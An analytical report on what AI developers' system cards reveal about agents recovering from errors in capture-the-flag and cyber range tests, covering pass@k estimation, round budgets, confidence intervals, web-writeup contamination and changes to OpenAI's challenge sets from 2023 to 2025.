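# What developer system cards show about AI agents recovering from errors in cyber tests, from GPT-4 to the reasoning models of 2025

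## What counts as evidence of recovery in a system card

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model, usually at release, describing how the developer tested it and what safeguards surround it. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* traces the form to the model card, a short document that researchers proposed in 2019 to accompany a trained model and describe its intended use and measured performance. The word "system" marks a wider scope. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023 as part of the GPT-4 technical report (OpenAI, 2023), OpenAI explains that its analysis often covers things outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Developers use these names loosely. Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards", and Google DeepMind spreads the same kind of material over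 technical reports, model cards and frontier safety reports. For simplicity, this report calls them all system cards.

Some system cards are very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 runs to more than 150 pages, about eight of which cover the hacking tests. Anthropic also posts short summaries on its Transparency Hub, but it refers readers to the full card for complete results (Anthropic, 2026), and anyone interested in how an agent handles failure will need the full version.

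Developers test hacking ability because a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software could do so for an attacker. In 2023, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was not vastly better at this than earlier models, though it might lower the cost of certain steps in an attack. By 2024, OpenAI was using the tests to give each model a cyber risk level from Low to Critical under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking severe risks. It would not deploy a model that stood above Medium after safety measures. OpenAI (2024) rated o1 Low. Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no cyber threshold when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, because the company was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause damage on the scale that the policy calls catastrophic. Anthropic still runs the tests because models could help unskilled groups attack poorly defended targets in bulk, or help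 poorly resourced states operate like the best hacking groups in the world.

A decision about risk depends much more on whether a model can complete an attack than on how it does so. Developers therefore don't need to measure recovery from errors, and the evidence of it in system cards is mostly a by-product.

The most common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, which developers borrowed from hacking competitions. The solver must exploit a deliberately weak system to obtain a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI's set for o1 had more than a hundred challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level, and those at the two upper levels required chaining at least two exploitation steps. A cyber range is an emulated network of several machines in which an agent must chain many steps to reach an objective. OpenAI (2025) introduced its first two ranges in the system card for o3 and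 o4-mini. Every step in the larger range is a known technique, but OpenAI explained that the range is hard because the agent must explore to find the weaknesses and work out the order of the steps itself.

CTFs and cyber ranges overlap. OpenAI describes the smaller of its ranges as closer to a CTF, and Anthropic has a category of CTFs that spans several networked machines. For recovery, the number of steps in a task matters more than its label, because an agent can go wrong at more points in a longer task.

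In both kinds of test, the model works as an agent. It issues a command, reads the output, and then issues the next command. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, passes it their output, and manages its context (the text available to it at any moment). An attempt, which OpenAI calls a rollout, is one complete run from a fresh start until the model succeeds, fails, or reaches a limit set by the testers, such as 60 rounds of tool use in the o1 tests.

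### One run, followed through

In a hypothetical example, a town library asks an AI agent how many of its loans were overdue in March. The agent has a file of the loan records and a program for searching the library's catalogue. It writes a short script to count the late returns, runs it, and gets zero.

The script returns 0 without an error message. An agent that writes down "0" and stops has failed, because it never noticed that anything was wrong. The agent in this example finds zero implausible for a whole month, so it prints the first few lines of the file and sees that the month is written as "Mar", while the script searches for "03". It changes one line, runs the script again and gets 212. The agent has fixed an error by changing one step while keeping the same plan.

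Then a check reveals a worse problem. The records stop on 16 March because whoever exported the file cut it short, so fixing the script can't recover the missing fortnight. The agent abandons the file, queries the catalogue program one day at a time, and gets 431. It has changed its strategy but kept the same goal. The old method is still useful, since both methods should agree up to 16 March.

Suppose the agent had handed in 212 and failed, and the tester then wiped everything and started a new copy with the same instructions. The new copy has no memory of the first. It may open the catalogue program straight away, never touch the broken file, and answer 431 within a minute. The tester records the task as solved, but neither copy recovered from an error. The second run was a repeated attempt that the tester decided to make.

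Recovery within an attempt means noticing that a step has failed and repairing it, or changing strategy, before the attempt ends. This is different from succeeding over repeated attempts, which many headline scores are based on. In the Claude Opus 4.5 tests, Anthropic reports success over 30 trials, where one lucky run is enough.

An agent can also fix errors without changing strategy when it should, or change strategy when it only needed to fix an error, so more willingness to change is not always an improvement. Dropping the file at the first zero would have meant abandoning a usable method because of one bad line. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested o3 for OpenAI, saw roughly this problem in the model, which sometimes mistook a tactical setback for a serious failing and replaced its whole strategy. OpenAI had reported something closer to the opposite with o1, which could correct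 mistakes in its code but sometimes failed to move on when its first strategy did not work.

There are in-between cases. In an appendix to the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes a tool with which the model can clear its own context and begin again from the original task prompt, while its progress on the task and any saved notes survive. That looks like a fresh start but belongs inside the attempt, because the agent chooses it and keeps what it has built. (The tools that Anthropic lists for the cyber tests are only a code editor and a terminal, so the complication does not seem to arise there.)

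All this became more pressing with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before they act or answer. In the o1 card, OpenAI writes that such models learn to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". That is close to a definition of recovery and a good reason to look for it. But the words describe what the training is meant to do, without measuring whether the models recover. OpenAI also repeats them in the o3 and o4-mini card and in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so readers can't use them to compare the three generations.

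### The four kinds of evidence

Most of what a card offers is a final score, the share of tasks that the model solved. Such a score mixes knowledge of the relevant weakness, planning, skill with tools, and recovery. A little arithmetic shows how thoroughly recovery can disappear into the total. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each works first time with probability *p*, that the agent repairs or gets round a failed step with probability *r*, and that the steps are independent. The chance of finishing is then

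(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)^*n*

Suppose a task has ten steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a failure finishes about 60% of its attempts. So does an agent that gets each step right only 90% of the time but recovers from half its failures. A successor to either agent could score 82%. The first agent's successor could do so by getting each step right 98% of the time, still with no recovery, and the second's by recovering from four fifths of its failures while still getting 90% of steps right. The overall scores alone don't show which of these changes happened. Real tasks add further unknowns, since steps differ in difficulty and repairs use up the limit.

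OpenAI's explanations for higher scores also do not establish that its agents recovered from more errors. It attributed the higher CTF scores of o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and an ability to use long rollouts. Longer productive runs may well contain more recovery, but they may also just contain more steps. The score of ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI system that browses and runs code, rose without any change to the model. It had solved one range scenario in none of 16 trials, and when OpenAI ran 30 trials for the GPT-5 card, it solved the scenario once. OpenAI attributes the higher score to the larger number of trials.

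The harness, the software around the model, can make a score too high or too low. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, ran o1 on a set of general agent tasks and estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, some of them because the model misused its tools. METR's adapted harness had the system choose among six options at each step. If that selection filters out a bad move, the agent never has to recover from it, so some apparent resilience may come from the harness rather than the model.

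A card may instead give scores under different amounts of help. In its first ranges, OpenAI ran the same scenario with no help, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. If an agent fails alone but succeeds with the plan, exploration or planning probably held it back, and it could make whatever repairs the remaining work required. A single score can't show this. But help also removes occasions for recovery. The library agent would do better if it were told at the outset that the file stops on 16 March, but only because it would have one less failure to deal with.

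Milestones, the intermediate steps that a tester records even when the whole task fails, show where attempts stall. If a newer model gets past a point where every older model stopped, recovery is one of several possible explanations. Milestones don't show how an attempt reached them, so an attempt that succeeded on the first try and one that needed nine repairs are recorded the same way. OpenAI also left out some necessary steps because they are hard to detect in the record of a run, and it calls the result "only a rough measure of progress".

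Written remarks and transcripts are the only evidence in which a reader can see both a failure and the agent's response to it. The GPT-5 card includes a good example from Pattern Labs, in a network exercise that o3 had not solved. GPT-5 first attacked the target machine directly and failed. It then surveyed the network, read the log files on a shared file server, briefly tried two other machines, and returned to the target by an indirect route that the logs had revealed. This is a change of strategy within one attempt, based on information the agent gathered after its first approach failed, and a percentage could not show it.

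This account does not show how often the model does this. The card includes the exercise because the solution shows off the model's capabilities, and the account follows only one of several solutions, with no failed attempts for comparison. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in 2023, when it warned that the examples in the GPT-4 card were "cherry picked". Written remarks can also be vague about frequency. OpenAI writes that o1 "sometimes" failed to change strategy, which could mean one attempt in twenty or one in two.

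A direct measure of recovery would be the share of attempts with a failed step in which the agent still succeeded, ideally with repairs and changes of strategy counted separately. The cyber sections of the cards for o1, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 do not include this figure. Any judgement about recovery therefore has to combine weaker kinds of evidence, and it is strongest where a transcript or remark explains a difference that also appears in scores from the same test.

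### The main cards, March 2023 to December 2025

- OpenAI: GPT-4 (March 2023); GPT-4o (August 2024); o1-preview and o1-mini (September 2024); o1 (December 2024); o3-mini (January 2025); deep research (February 2025); GPT-4.5 (February 2025); o3 and o4-mini (April 2025); ChatGPT agent (July 2025); GPT-5 (August 2025); GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025); GPT-5.2 (December 2025).
- Anthropic: Claude 3 (March 2024), with additions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June and October 2024); Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025); Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025); Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025); Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025); Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025); Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).
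- Google DeepMind: Gemini 1.0 technical report (December 2023); Gemini 1.5 technical report (February 2024, with later revisions); Gemini 2.5 Pro model card (April 2025); Gemini 2.5 technical report (June 2025); Gemini 3 Pro model card and frontier safety report (November 2025).

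## Separating repeated attempts from recovery within one attempt

Most of OpenAI's headline hacking scores give the chance that a model solves a task at least once in 10 or 12 attempts. To judge how much of a score could come from restarting rather than from recovering within an attempt, readers need to know how OpenAI calculated the score, how many attempts it ran and how long each attempt could last.

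### The pass@k estimator

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the standard way to estimate it. The tester runs *n* attempts at a task, where *n* is at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

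Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible choices that contain no success, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one. The tester then averages this value over all tasks.

There are two simpler methods. The first is to run exactly *k* attempts and check whether any succeeded, which is right on average but noisy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) labels this method biased, but Chen and colleagues count it as unbiased. The second is to take the observed success rate *p* and compute 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is too low on average. With one success in 30 attempts and *k* = 12, it gives 33%, while the standard estimator gives 40%.

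Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one try each and 70.2% with 100 tries. None of that gain came from recovery, because Codex wrote each function in a single pass, without error messages to work from. They reasoned that programmers work through several approaches and bug fixes, and that drawing many samples approximates this process. That made sense for Codex because it couldn't revise its work. An agent in a CTF can, so its repeated attempts are in addition to any errors it fixes within each attempt.

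Chen and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, rises with *k*. For one model, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A tester can therefore raise pass@k by making attempts more varied, without making the agent better at handling failure.

### "The best set of rollouts"

OpenAI doesn't state its estimator in the CTF passages of the cards for GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, deep research, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. For o1, OpenAI writes only that the model had 12 attempts at each task, and the o3-mini card (OpenAI, 2025) has the same wording. That wording would fit either the standard estimator or a simple count over 12 attempts.

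OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a web research agent, has a longer description that is harder to interpret. OpenAI ran 16 rollouts of each challenge, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". The same phrase appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the GPT-5 card.

OpenAI may have used the standard estimator with *n* = 16 and *k* = 12. A task that the agent solved once in 16 attempts would then count as 75% solved, and a task that it solved twice as 95%. But "best set" could also mean that OpenAI picked the best 12 of the 16 attempts. A single success would then count as 100%, and the score would be pass@16. A "set" might even be a batch of attempts under one configuration, with OpenAI reporting the batch that did best. Selecting the highest of several noisy results would push scores up.

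Using the best 12 attempts instead of the standard estimator changes a task's score by at most 25 points, and it mostly matters for tasks that the agent solved once or twice. The effect on a whole test is probably modest, but those tasks are at the edge of a model's ability, where a small improvement is most likely to show up.

Pass@12 counts successes that come from restarting, and it can also hide a large improvement in recovery, even under the standard estimator. An agent that solves a task in 3 of 16 attempts already has a pass@12 of 99.3%. If its successor recovers from errors far better and solves the same task in 15 of 16 attempts, pass@1 rises from 19% to 94%, but pass@12 rises by less than one percentage point.

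### One solve in 30 trials

Pass@1 and pass@12 can be far apart. In the trials for the GPT-5 card, ChatGPT agent succeeded once in 30 attempts at a small cyber range scenario called simple privilege escalation. Its pass@1 is therefore 1/30, or 3.3%. Its pass@12 is 12/30, or 40%, because that is the chance that 12 trials drawn at random from the 30 include the successful one.

In the same tests, gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family, solved the scenario twice. That gives a pass@1 of 6.7% and a pass@12 of 1 − (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or about 65%. The one additional success raises pass@12 by 25 percentage points, but it is very weak evidence of a difference between the models. With three successes in total, one model must come out ahead, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead half the time even if the models were equally able. OpenAI had another reason to call it the better performer,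 because it also did better with hints.

ChatGPT agent's earlier 0 out of 16 doesn't conflict with this result. An agent with a true success rate of 1 in 30 has a (29/30)^16, or about 58%, chance of failing all 16 attempts. Even an agent with a true rate of 17% would fail all 16 about 5% of the time, and it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 89% of the time. An estimated pass@12 of zero is therefore compatible with a true value almost anywhere below 89%.

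OpenAI's explanation that the score was higher because there were more trials is therefore only partly right. With a true success rate of 1 in 30, the chance of seeing at least one success rises from 42% in 16 trials to 64% in 30. But a single success produces a score of 75% in 16 trials and only 40% in 30. If OpenAI used the standard estimator, these two effects cancel out, and the score would average about 33% with either number of trials, though it would be more precise with 30.

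The choice of *k* also affects comparisons within the GPT-5 card. OpenAI reports the unaided range results at pass@12 and the results with hints at pass@1. An agent that succeeded in 6 of 30 trials with hints would score 20%, while one that succeeded in only 1 of 30 without hints would score 40%.

### Failures that restarting does not fix

If every task in a test were equally hard, 12 attempts would turn even a modest success rate into a near-perfect score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers pass@12. Chen and colleagues show three problems that Codex solved 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time per attempt, an average of 36%. Over 12 attempts, those rates would rise to nearly 100%, 89% and 6%, an average of 65%. If all three problems had a 36% success rate per attempt, the average would reach 99.5%.

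The deep research results follow the same pattern. On professional CTFs, with browsing, the model scored 29.6% at pass@1 and 70% at pass@12. If every challenge had a success rate of 29.6%, 12 attempts would have solved 1 − 0.704^12 of them, or about 98.5%. The shortfall means failures cluster in certain tasks. Both figures fit almost exactly if the model never solves 30% of the challenges and solves each of the others in 42% of attempts. Other distributions of difficulty would also fit, but all include a sizeable group of tasks on which a fresh start rarely helps. This group is smaller at the easier levels. Pass@12 was 92% for high-school challenges and 91% for collegiate ones, whereas equal difficulty within each level would have given more than 99.9%.

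In some attempts, the model found published solutions online, and pass@1 fell to 17.7% once OpenAI removed those attempts. Some of the clustering may therefore reflect which challenges had solutions on the web. If "best set" means that OpenAI picked the best 12 attempts, however, the true pass@12 is below 70%, and the failures cluster even more.

An agent that fails a task in every attempt may lack knowledge that retrying won't supply, or it may choose the same wrong strategy every time and never leave it, which would be a failure of recovery. The scores don't distinguish between these. Tasks that the agent solves in only some attempts are more informative. The agent can find a route to the flag on these tasks but often misses it, so better recovery could help a lot. An agent that dropped each failing approach and tried others until one worked would have a pass@1 close to its pass@12.

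A narrowing gap between the two scores from one model to the next would therefore be some evidence of better recovery, but not proof, because a model that more often picks the right approach at the start would also narrow the gap. The comparison also requires both scores for the same tasks, which OpenAI rarely provides for CTFs. In its contamination analysis for deep research, OpenAI used pass@1 because filtering left some challenges with fewer than 12 valid attempts.

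### How round budgets limit recovery

The number of attempts limits how many times an agent can start again. Within each attempt, the agent can correct its mistakes only until it reaches the round budget, which is the maximum number of tool calls or turns.

| Test | Attempts per task | Limit on each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CTFs | 10 | 30 rounds of tool use |
| o1, CTFs | 12 | 60 rounds of tool use |
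| o3-mini, CTFs | 12 | 60 rounds of tool use |
| Deep research, CTFs | 16, reported as pass@12 | no figure |
| ChatGPT agent, CTFs | 16, reported as pass@12 | no figure |
| GPT-5, CTFs | 16, reported as pass@12 | no figure |
| GPT-5, Pattern Labs' challenges | several | 50 turns |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini card doesn't seem to give a figure for CTF rounds either. Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 fewer turns than o1 had rounds, but it reported average success rates, and restarts don't inflate an average.

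Suppose a challenge takes 24 rounds if nothing goes wrong. Each error adds six rounds, because the agent has to notice the problem, inspect the output, change something and run it again. With a budget of 30 rounds, the agent can fix one error and still finish. With 50 it can fix four, and with 60 it can fix six. Changing strategy uses up more rounds, because the agent also loses those it spent on the old strategy. If it spends 20 rounds on a dead end, an agent with a 30-round budget has only 10 left and can't finish the 24-round solution, however good its new plan is. An agent with a 60-round budget has 40 left, which is more than enough.

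GPT-4o had up to 300 rounds per task across all attempts and o1 had up to 720, so both the model and the room for recovery changed. Two models could also rank differently depending on how the tester divides the rounds. Twelve attempts of 60 rounds let a model restart many times, while a single attempt of 720 rounds would allow no restarts but give it much longer to repair its mistakes.

A budget affects the result only if attempts reach it, and OpenAI doesn't report how many did. Some attempts ended for other reasons. GPT-4o sometimes printed large files that filled its context window, which can severely hamper an attempt even when rounds remain. In the range tests, gpt-5-thinking did worse than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and OpenAI thought this was probably because it typically ran for less time. If so, a larger budget might not have helped it.

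Rounds are also an imperfect measure of an agent's opportunities to correct itself. An agent can write one script that tries ten options in a single round. A reasoning model can consider a plan, find a flaw and discard it before making any tool call, without using a round. Two models with the same limit of 60 rounds may therefore have quite different opportunities.

### What the confidence intervals leave out

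With so few attempts per task, chance can change a score considerably. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI uses a bootstrap to calculate 95% confidence intervals for pass@1. This method repeatedly draws random samples from the observed attempts at each task and recalculates the score to measure how much it varies. The set of tasks stays the same.

The resulting interval estimates how much the score would change if the same model tried the same tasks again. It doesn't cover the effect of selecting different but similar tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can understate uncertainty for very small datasets. According to the deep research card, this is because the method ignores variation in difficulty between problems.

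When failures cluster, accounting for the choice of tasks can make the margin of error much wider. For example, under the mixture that fits the deep research scores, a test with 40 tasks and 16 attempts at each would have a margin of about 3 percentage points on either side of the score if only the attempts were resampled. The margin would be about 7 points if the choice of tasks were also taken into account.

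The narrower margin is less misleading when comparing two models on identical tasks, because both face the same mix of easy and hard challenges. But in the o3-mini card, the scores for older models came from slightly older versions of the challenges, so this reasoning does not fully apply there. OpenAI also describes the intervals only for pass@1, while the CTF scores in the card's text are for 12 attempts and have no margin.

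The method can't measure uncertainty for tasks that the agent never solved. If all 12 attempts failed, every redraw also contains 12 failures, so the task adds nothing to the width of the interval. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 22% would fail 12 times in a row about one time in twenty. OpenAI warns that its bounds can be too tight when a pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. Many of the hard challenges where a newer model's better recovery would first become visible meet both conditions.

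## Reading OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores across versions

OpenAI's first score for o1-preview on professional CTF challenges, in September 2024, was 2.5%. By April 2025, the best score by an OpenAI model without browsing was 59%. Part of that rise came from changes to the test and to the model versions OpenAI ran. OpenAI rebuilt its challenge set in July 2025, so its later scores of 27% and 76% are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

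The table lists the scores OpenAI published for its reasoning models. The rows up to deep research are for post-mitigation versions, OpenAI's term for models after the safety training used for release. The table omits GPT-4o because OpenAI gave it fewer and shorter attempts.

| Card | Model version | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview, near-final | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | 12 attempts |
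| Sept 2024 | o1-preview, final | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% | 12 attempts |
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% | 12 attempts |
| Dec 2024 | o1-preview, restated | 50% | 25% | 16% | 12 attempts |
| Dec 2024 | o1, near-final | 46% | 13% | 13% | 12 attempts |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | 12 attempts |
| Feb 2025 | deep research, no browsing | 82% | 55% | 47% | pass@12 from 16 runs |
| Feb 2025 | deep research, browsing | 92% | 91% | 70% | pass@12 from 16 runs |
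| Apr 2025 | o4-mini, no browsing | 80% | 55% | 41% | pass@12 from 16 runs |
| Apr 2025 | o3, no browsing | 89% | 68% | 59% | pass@12 from 16 runs |

### Three sets of scores for o1-preview

The first two rows come from the same card. OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview and then the final one, and found what it called a "nontrivial uplift". The high-school score rose by 16 points and the professional score nearly tripled. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but notes that the final version roughly matched the pre-mitigation model, which lacked the extra safety training. So the near-final version may have scored low because its safety training interfered, for instance by making it refuse some tasks. If so, the final version could have scored higher without being any better at hacking or at handling errors.

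That gap between two versions of one model is much larger than the gap between the final o1-preview and its successor, o1, which scored 43% and 46% on the same level. The o1 that OpenAI tested in December was a near-final version, and OpenAI warned that the production model's numbers might vary.

In the December card, OpenAI also gave o1-preview a third set of scores: 50%, 25% and 16%. It wrote that the CTF results "differ slightly" from those in the earlier card because of "updated evaluation methodology", but the professional score more than doubled and the collegiate score rose from 0% to 25%. Both cards give 12 attempts and up to 60 rounds of tool use, so neither setting explains the change. OpenAI doesn't describe what it updated.

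The word "slightly" may be fair. OpenAI said in a September footnote that the professional subset was much larger than the collegiate one. If the collegiate subset had 24 challenges, for example, a score of 25% would mean six solved challenges and 13% would mean three. A few extra solves would be a small change across the full set of more than a hundred challenges, even if they made a large difference to the percentage for a small subset.

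In the December card, which restates o1-preview's score alongside o1's, o1 solved about half as many collegiate challenges as o1-preview. Taking each model's score from its own card would instead suggest a rise from 0% to 13%. OpenAI attributed o1's lower score largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which has little to do with whether a model can recover from a failed step.

In the same September footnote, OpenAI reported that o1-preview and o1-mini both did better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones, partly because the professional subset was larger and more varied. OpenAI added that most of the two models' solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one case, a simple technique worked on a challenge built around an advanced one. OpenAI's in-house expert had assigned the difficulty levels by judging what skills each challenge required.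 If a shortcut replaces several steps with one, the agent has fewer chances to go wrong, so solving a professional challenge that way is weak evidence of how the agent copes with a long chain of steps.

### Repaired challenges and old scores

OpenAI also updated "a few challenges", under 10% of the set, to fix startup problems and other bugs, according to the o3-mini card. It didn't rerun the older models, but copied their scores from earlier cards and labelled them "for reference only". It repeated the warning a month later in the deep research card, saying that the scores carried over for o1 and GPT-4o might be too low.

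That error can make progress between generations look larger than it is. If a challenge's server never starts, no agent can solve it in the intended way, however good it is at fixing its own mistakes. Once the testers repair the server, a newer model gets a fair try that the older model never had, and any extra solves count toward its score.

Repairs to just under 10% of the set could in principle account for the eight-point rises in both the collegiate and professional scores from o1 to o3-mini. They are a much less likely explanation for the 46-point professional rise from o1 to o3. For repairs to explain all of that rise, every repaired challenge would have to be professional, o3 would have to solve all of them after o1 had solved none, and professional challenges would have to make up less than about 22% of the set. Since the professional subset was much larger than the collegiate one,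 most of the set would then have to be at high-school level, which seems unlikely.

Scores are easier to compare from o3-mini onwards, because OpenAI used the repaired challenges from then on. The best pair to compare is probably o3-mini and o4-mini, since both are the small model of their generation and OpenAI tested o4-mini without browsing. Between January and April 2025, the professional score rose from 21% to 41% and the collegiate score from 21% to 55%. OpenAI gave o3-mini 12 attempts but calculated o4-mini's pass@12 from 16 attempts, and it reported a round limit only for o3-mini. These differences alone are unlikely to explain the 34-point rise on collegiate challenges, unless o4-mini's round limit was much higher.

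The deep research card also makes a comparison that doesn't match its printed scores. OpenAI wrote that deep research scored "nearly 3x higher than o1 on Collegiate CTFs–even without browsing". The printed scores are 55% for deep research and 13% for o1, a ratio of 4.2, or at least 4 after allowing for rounding. With browsing, the ratio is 7. Other pairs of scores come closer to the claim. Deep research scored 2.6 times as high as o3-mini on collegiate challenges, and 2.9 times as high as the restated o1-preview on professional ones. OpenAI may have had another version of o1 in mind, or the sentence may date from an earlier draft. The claim understates the printed gap, so the mistake doesn't make the newer model look better, but it is safer to quote the two scores than the multiple.

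### Solutions found on the web

All the challenges were public, and many had published solutions, called writeups, that an agent with a browser could look up. OpenAI found many runs in which deep research had come across crucial steps, or the flag itself, in a writeup of the same challenge. This is contamination: the model has access to a task's published solution, through browsing or its training data. Some cases were harder to classify. The agent might find part of a writeup or a challenge's source code without looking for a solution, or it might search for a solution and find only writeups of other challenges. OpenAI believes the last case shouldn't count as contamination.

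To measure the effect, OpenAI removed the contaminated runs and recalculated pass@1:

| Level | All browsing runs | Contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After the removal, the scores with and without browsing were within each other's margin of error. OpenAI concluded that contamination was the main reason browsing had raised the scores.

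The two collegiate figures also put a rough lower limit on how common contamination was. Suppose that every contaminated run succeeded, which is the assumption that requires the fewest of them. If a share *f* of all runs was contaminated, then

*f* × 100% + (1 − *f*) × 39% = 56.8%

so *f* is about 29%. Since 29 of every 100 runs would then be contaminated successes, and about 57 of every 100 runs succeeded, contaminated runs made up at least half of the successes. The same calculation for professional challenges gives about 14% of runs and, again, roughly half of the successes. (This treats all runs as one pool. OpenAI may have averaged challenge by challenge, which would shift the numbers somewhat.)

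Some of those runs might have succeeded without the writeup, so the share of successes that depended on one could be lower. The filter may also have changed the mix of challenges. If the agent searched for help mainly when it was stuck, removing the runs where it found help would remove many hard cases and make the remaining score too high. But popular challenges may be both easier and more likely to have writeups, in which case removing those runs would make the score too low.

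An agent that gets stuck, searches the web and finds a published solution to that exact challenge has noticed a failure and changed its strategy, which fits the definition of recovery within an attempt. But the new strategy works only because the solution was already online, and the agent would have no such help against a system that nobody had written about. A high browsing score can therefore include many real changes of strategy and still be very weak evidence of recovery on a new problem.

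Repeated attempts magnify the effect of browsing because the agent needs to find a writeup in only one of them. The collegiate pass@12 was 91% with browsing and 55% without. On some challenges, filtering left fewer than 12 of the 16 runs, so at least five had been contaminated.

OpenAI included the contaminated runs in the estimate it compared with its threshold for high risk, and called that estimate its "most generous". This makes sense for a decision about risk, where a score that is too high is the safer mistake, but the estimate is unsuitable for comparing generations. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI plotted only the results without browsing, so o3's 68% on collegiate challenges should be compared with deep research's 55%. Comparing it with the 91% would make it look like a steep decline.

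Turning off the browser doesn't remove every source of contamination, because a model's training data may include a writeup of the challenge. OpenAI calls excluding test material from training an important step, but a public writeup can be copied to many places, so some copies may remain. A model that has memorized a solution gets its steps right the first time and has fewer errors to recover from.

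### How 59% became 27% and then 76%

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that CTF performance had improved from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) repeated both figures and OpenAI's remark that capabilities had grown as models became able to work longer on their own. Neither text identifies the challenge set or the metric. A reader who remembered o3's 59% from April could easily get the impression that GPT-5 was much worse than o3 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max then more than made up the difference.

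According to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI "refactored" its set of challenges for the ChatGPT agent card in July 2025. It added more recent challenges, balanced the types of challenge across difficulty levels, and removed tasks that were trivial or "failed to test meaningful cyber capabilities". So o3's 59% comes from the old set, and the two later figures come from the new one.

Removing easy tasks can greatly lower a score even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose an agent solves 59 of 100 challenges, and the testers then drop 40 that it always solves. It now solves 19 of 60, so its score falls from 59% to 32%.

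In the November card, OpenAI reported results only for professional challenges, using pass@12 from 16 runs, as it had since deep research. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the score in the card's chart as 76%, up from 50% for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier coding model.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also used pass@12 from 16 runs, but it showed the scores in a chart and gave no percentages in the text. The 27% is most likely a score on the professional challenges, because OpenAI set it beside another score on them.

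| Figure | Model | Set | Level and metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | o3, April 2025 | old | professional, pass@12 |
| 27% | GPT-5, August 2025 | new | probably professional, pass@12 |
| 50% | GPT-5-Codex | new | professional, pass@12 |
| 76% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | new | professional, pass@12 |

The GPT-5 card also helps explain the fall from 59% to 27%. OpenAI wrote that o3 had the highest professional score in that card and that gpt-5-thinking performed comparably to o3 on its cyber tests. If GPT-5 scored 27% and o3 was only somewhat better, o3 must also have scored far below 59% on the new set. Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from the harder set. Still, GPT-5 did not improve on o3 in professional challenges, and OpenAI wrote that neither of the two GPT-5 models it tested appeared to improve on earlier releases.

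A model can also score low on a hard set of challenges and still perform well against people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), writing for the research group Palisade Research, report entering GPT-5 in elite CTF competitions. In one of the year's hardest events it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. Competition rank differs from the share of challenges solved, since a team can finish high in a hard event while leaving many challenges unsolved. The software around the model was different too. But the result is a good reason not to read 27% as a sign that GPT-5 was a weak hacker.

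### Context compaction

Scores rose from 27% to 76% on the same set of challenges, very likely measured with the same metric. OpenAI's explanation for the rise is directly relevant to how agents recover from errors.

Every command an agent runs adds output to its context window, and the attempt may stall or end once the window is full. Context compaction summarises the earlier work so that the run can continue in a fresh window. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to work this way, and OpenAI let it use up to 10 context windows in the tests.

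According to OpenAI, compaction lets the model keep making coherent progress "instead of collapsing when the window fills". OpenAI named improved handling of long tasks as one of the main causes of the higher cyber scores, because most cyber challenges involve exploring many paths, and the output from each uses up the context window.

Compaction can let an agent try more paths, and so continue after more failures, even if it is no better at responding to any one of them. Suppose each path has a 5% chance of leading to the flag and uses a fifth of a context window. With one window, the agent can try five paths, and its chance of success is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If compaction gives it ten windows, it can try 50 paths, and its chance rises to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

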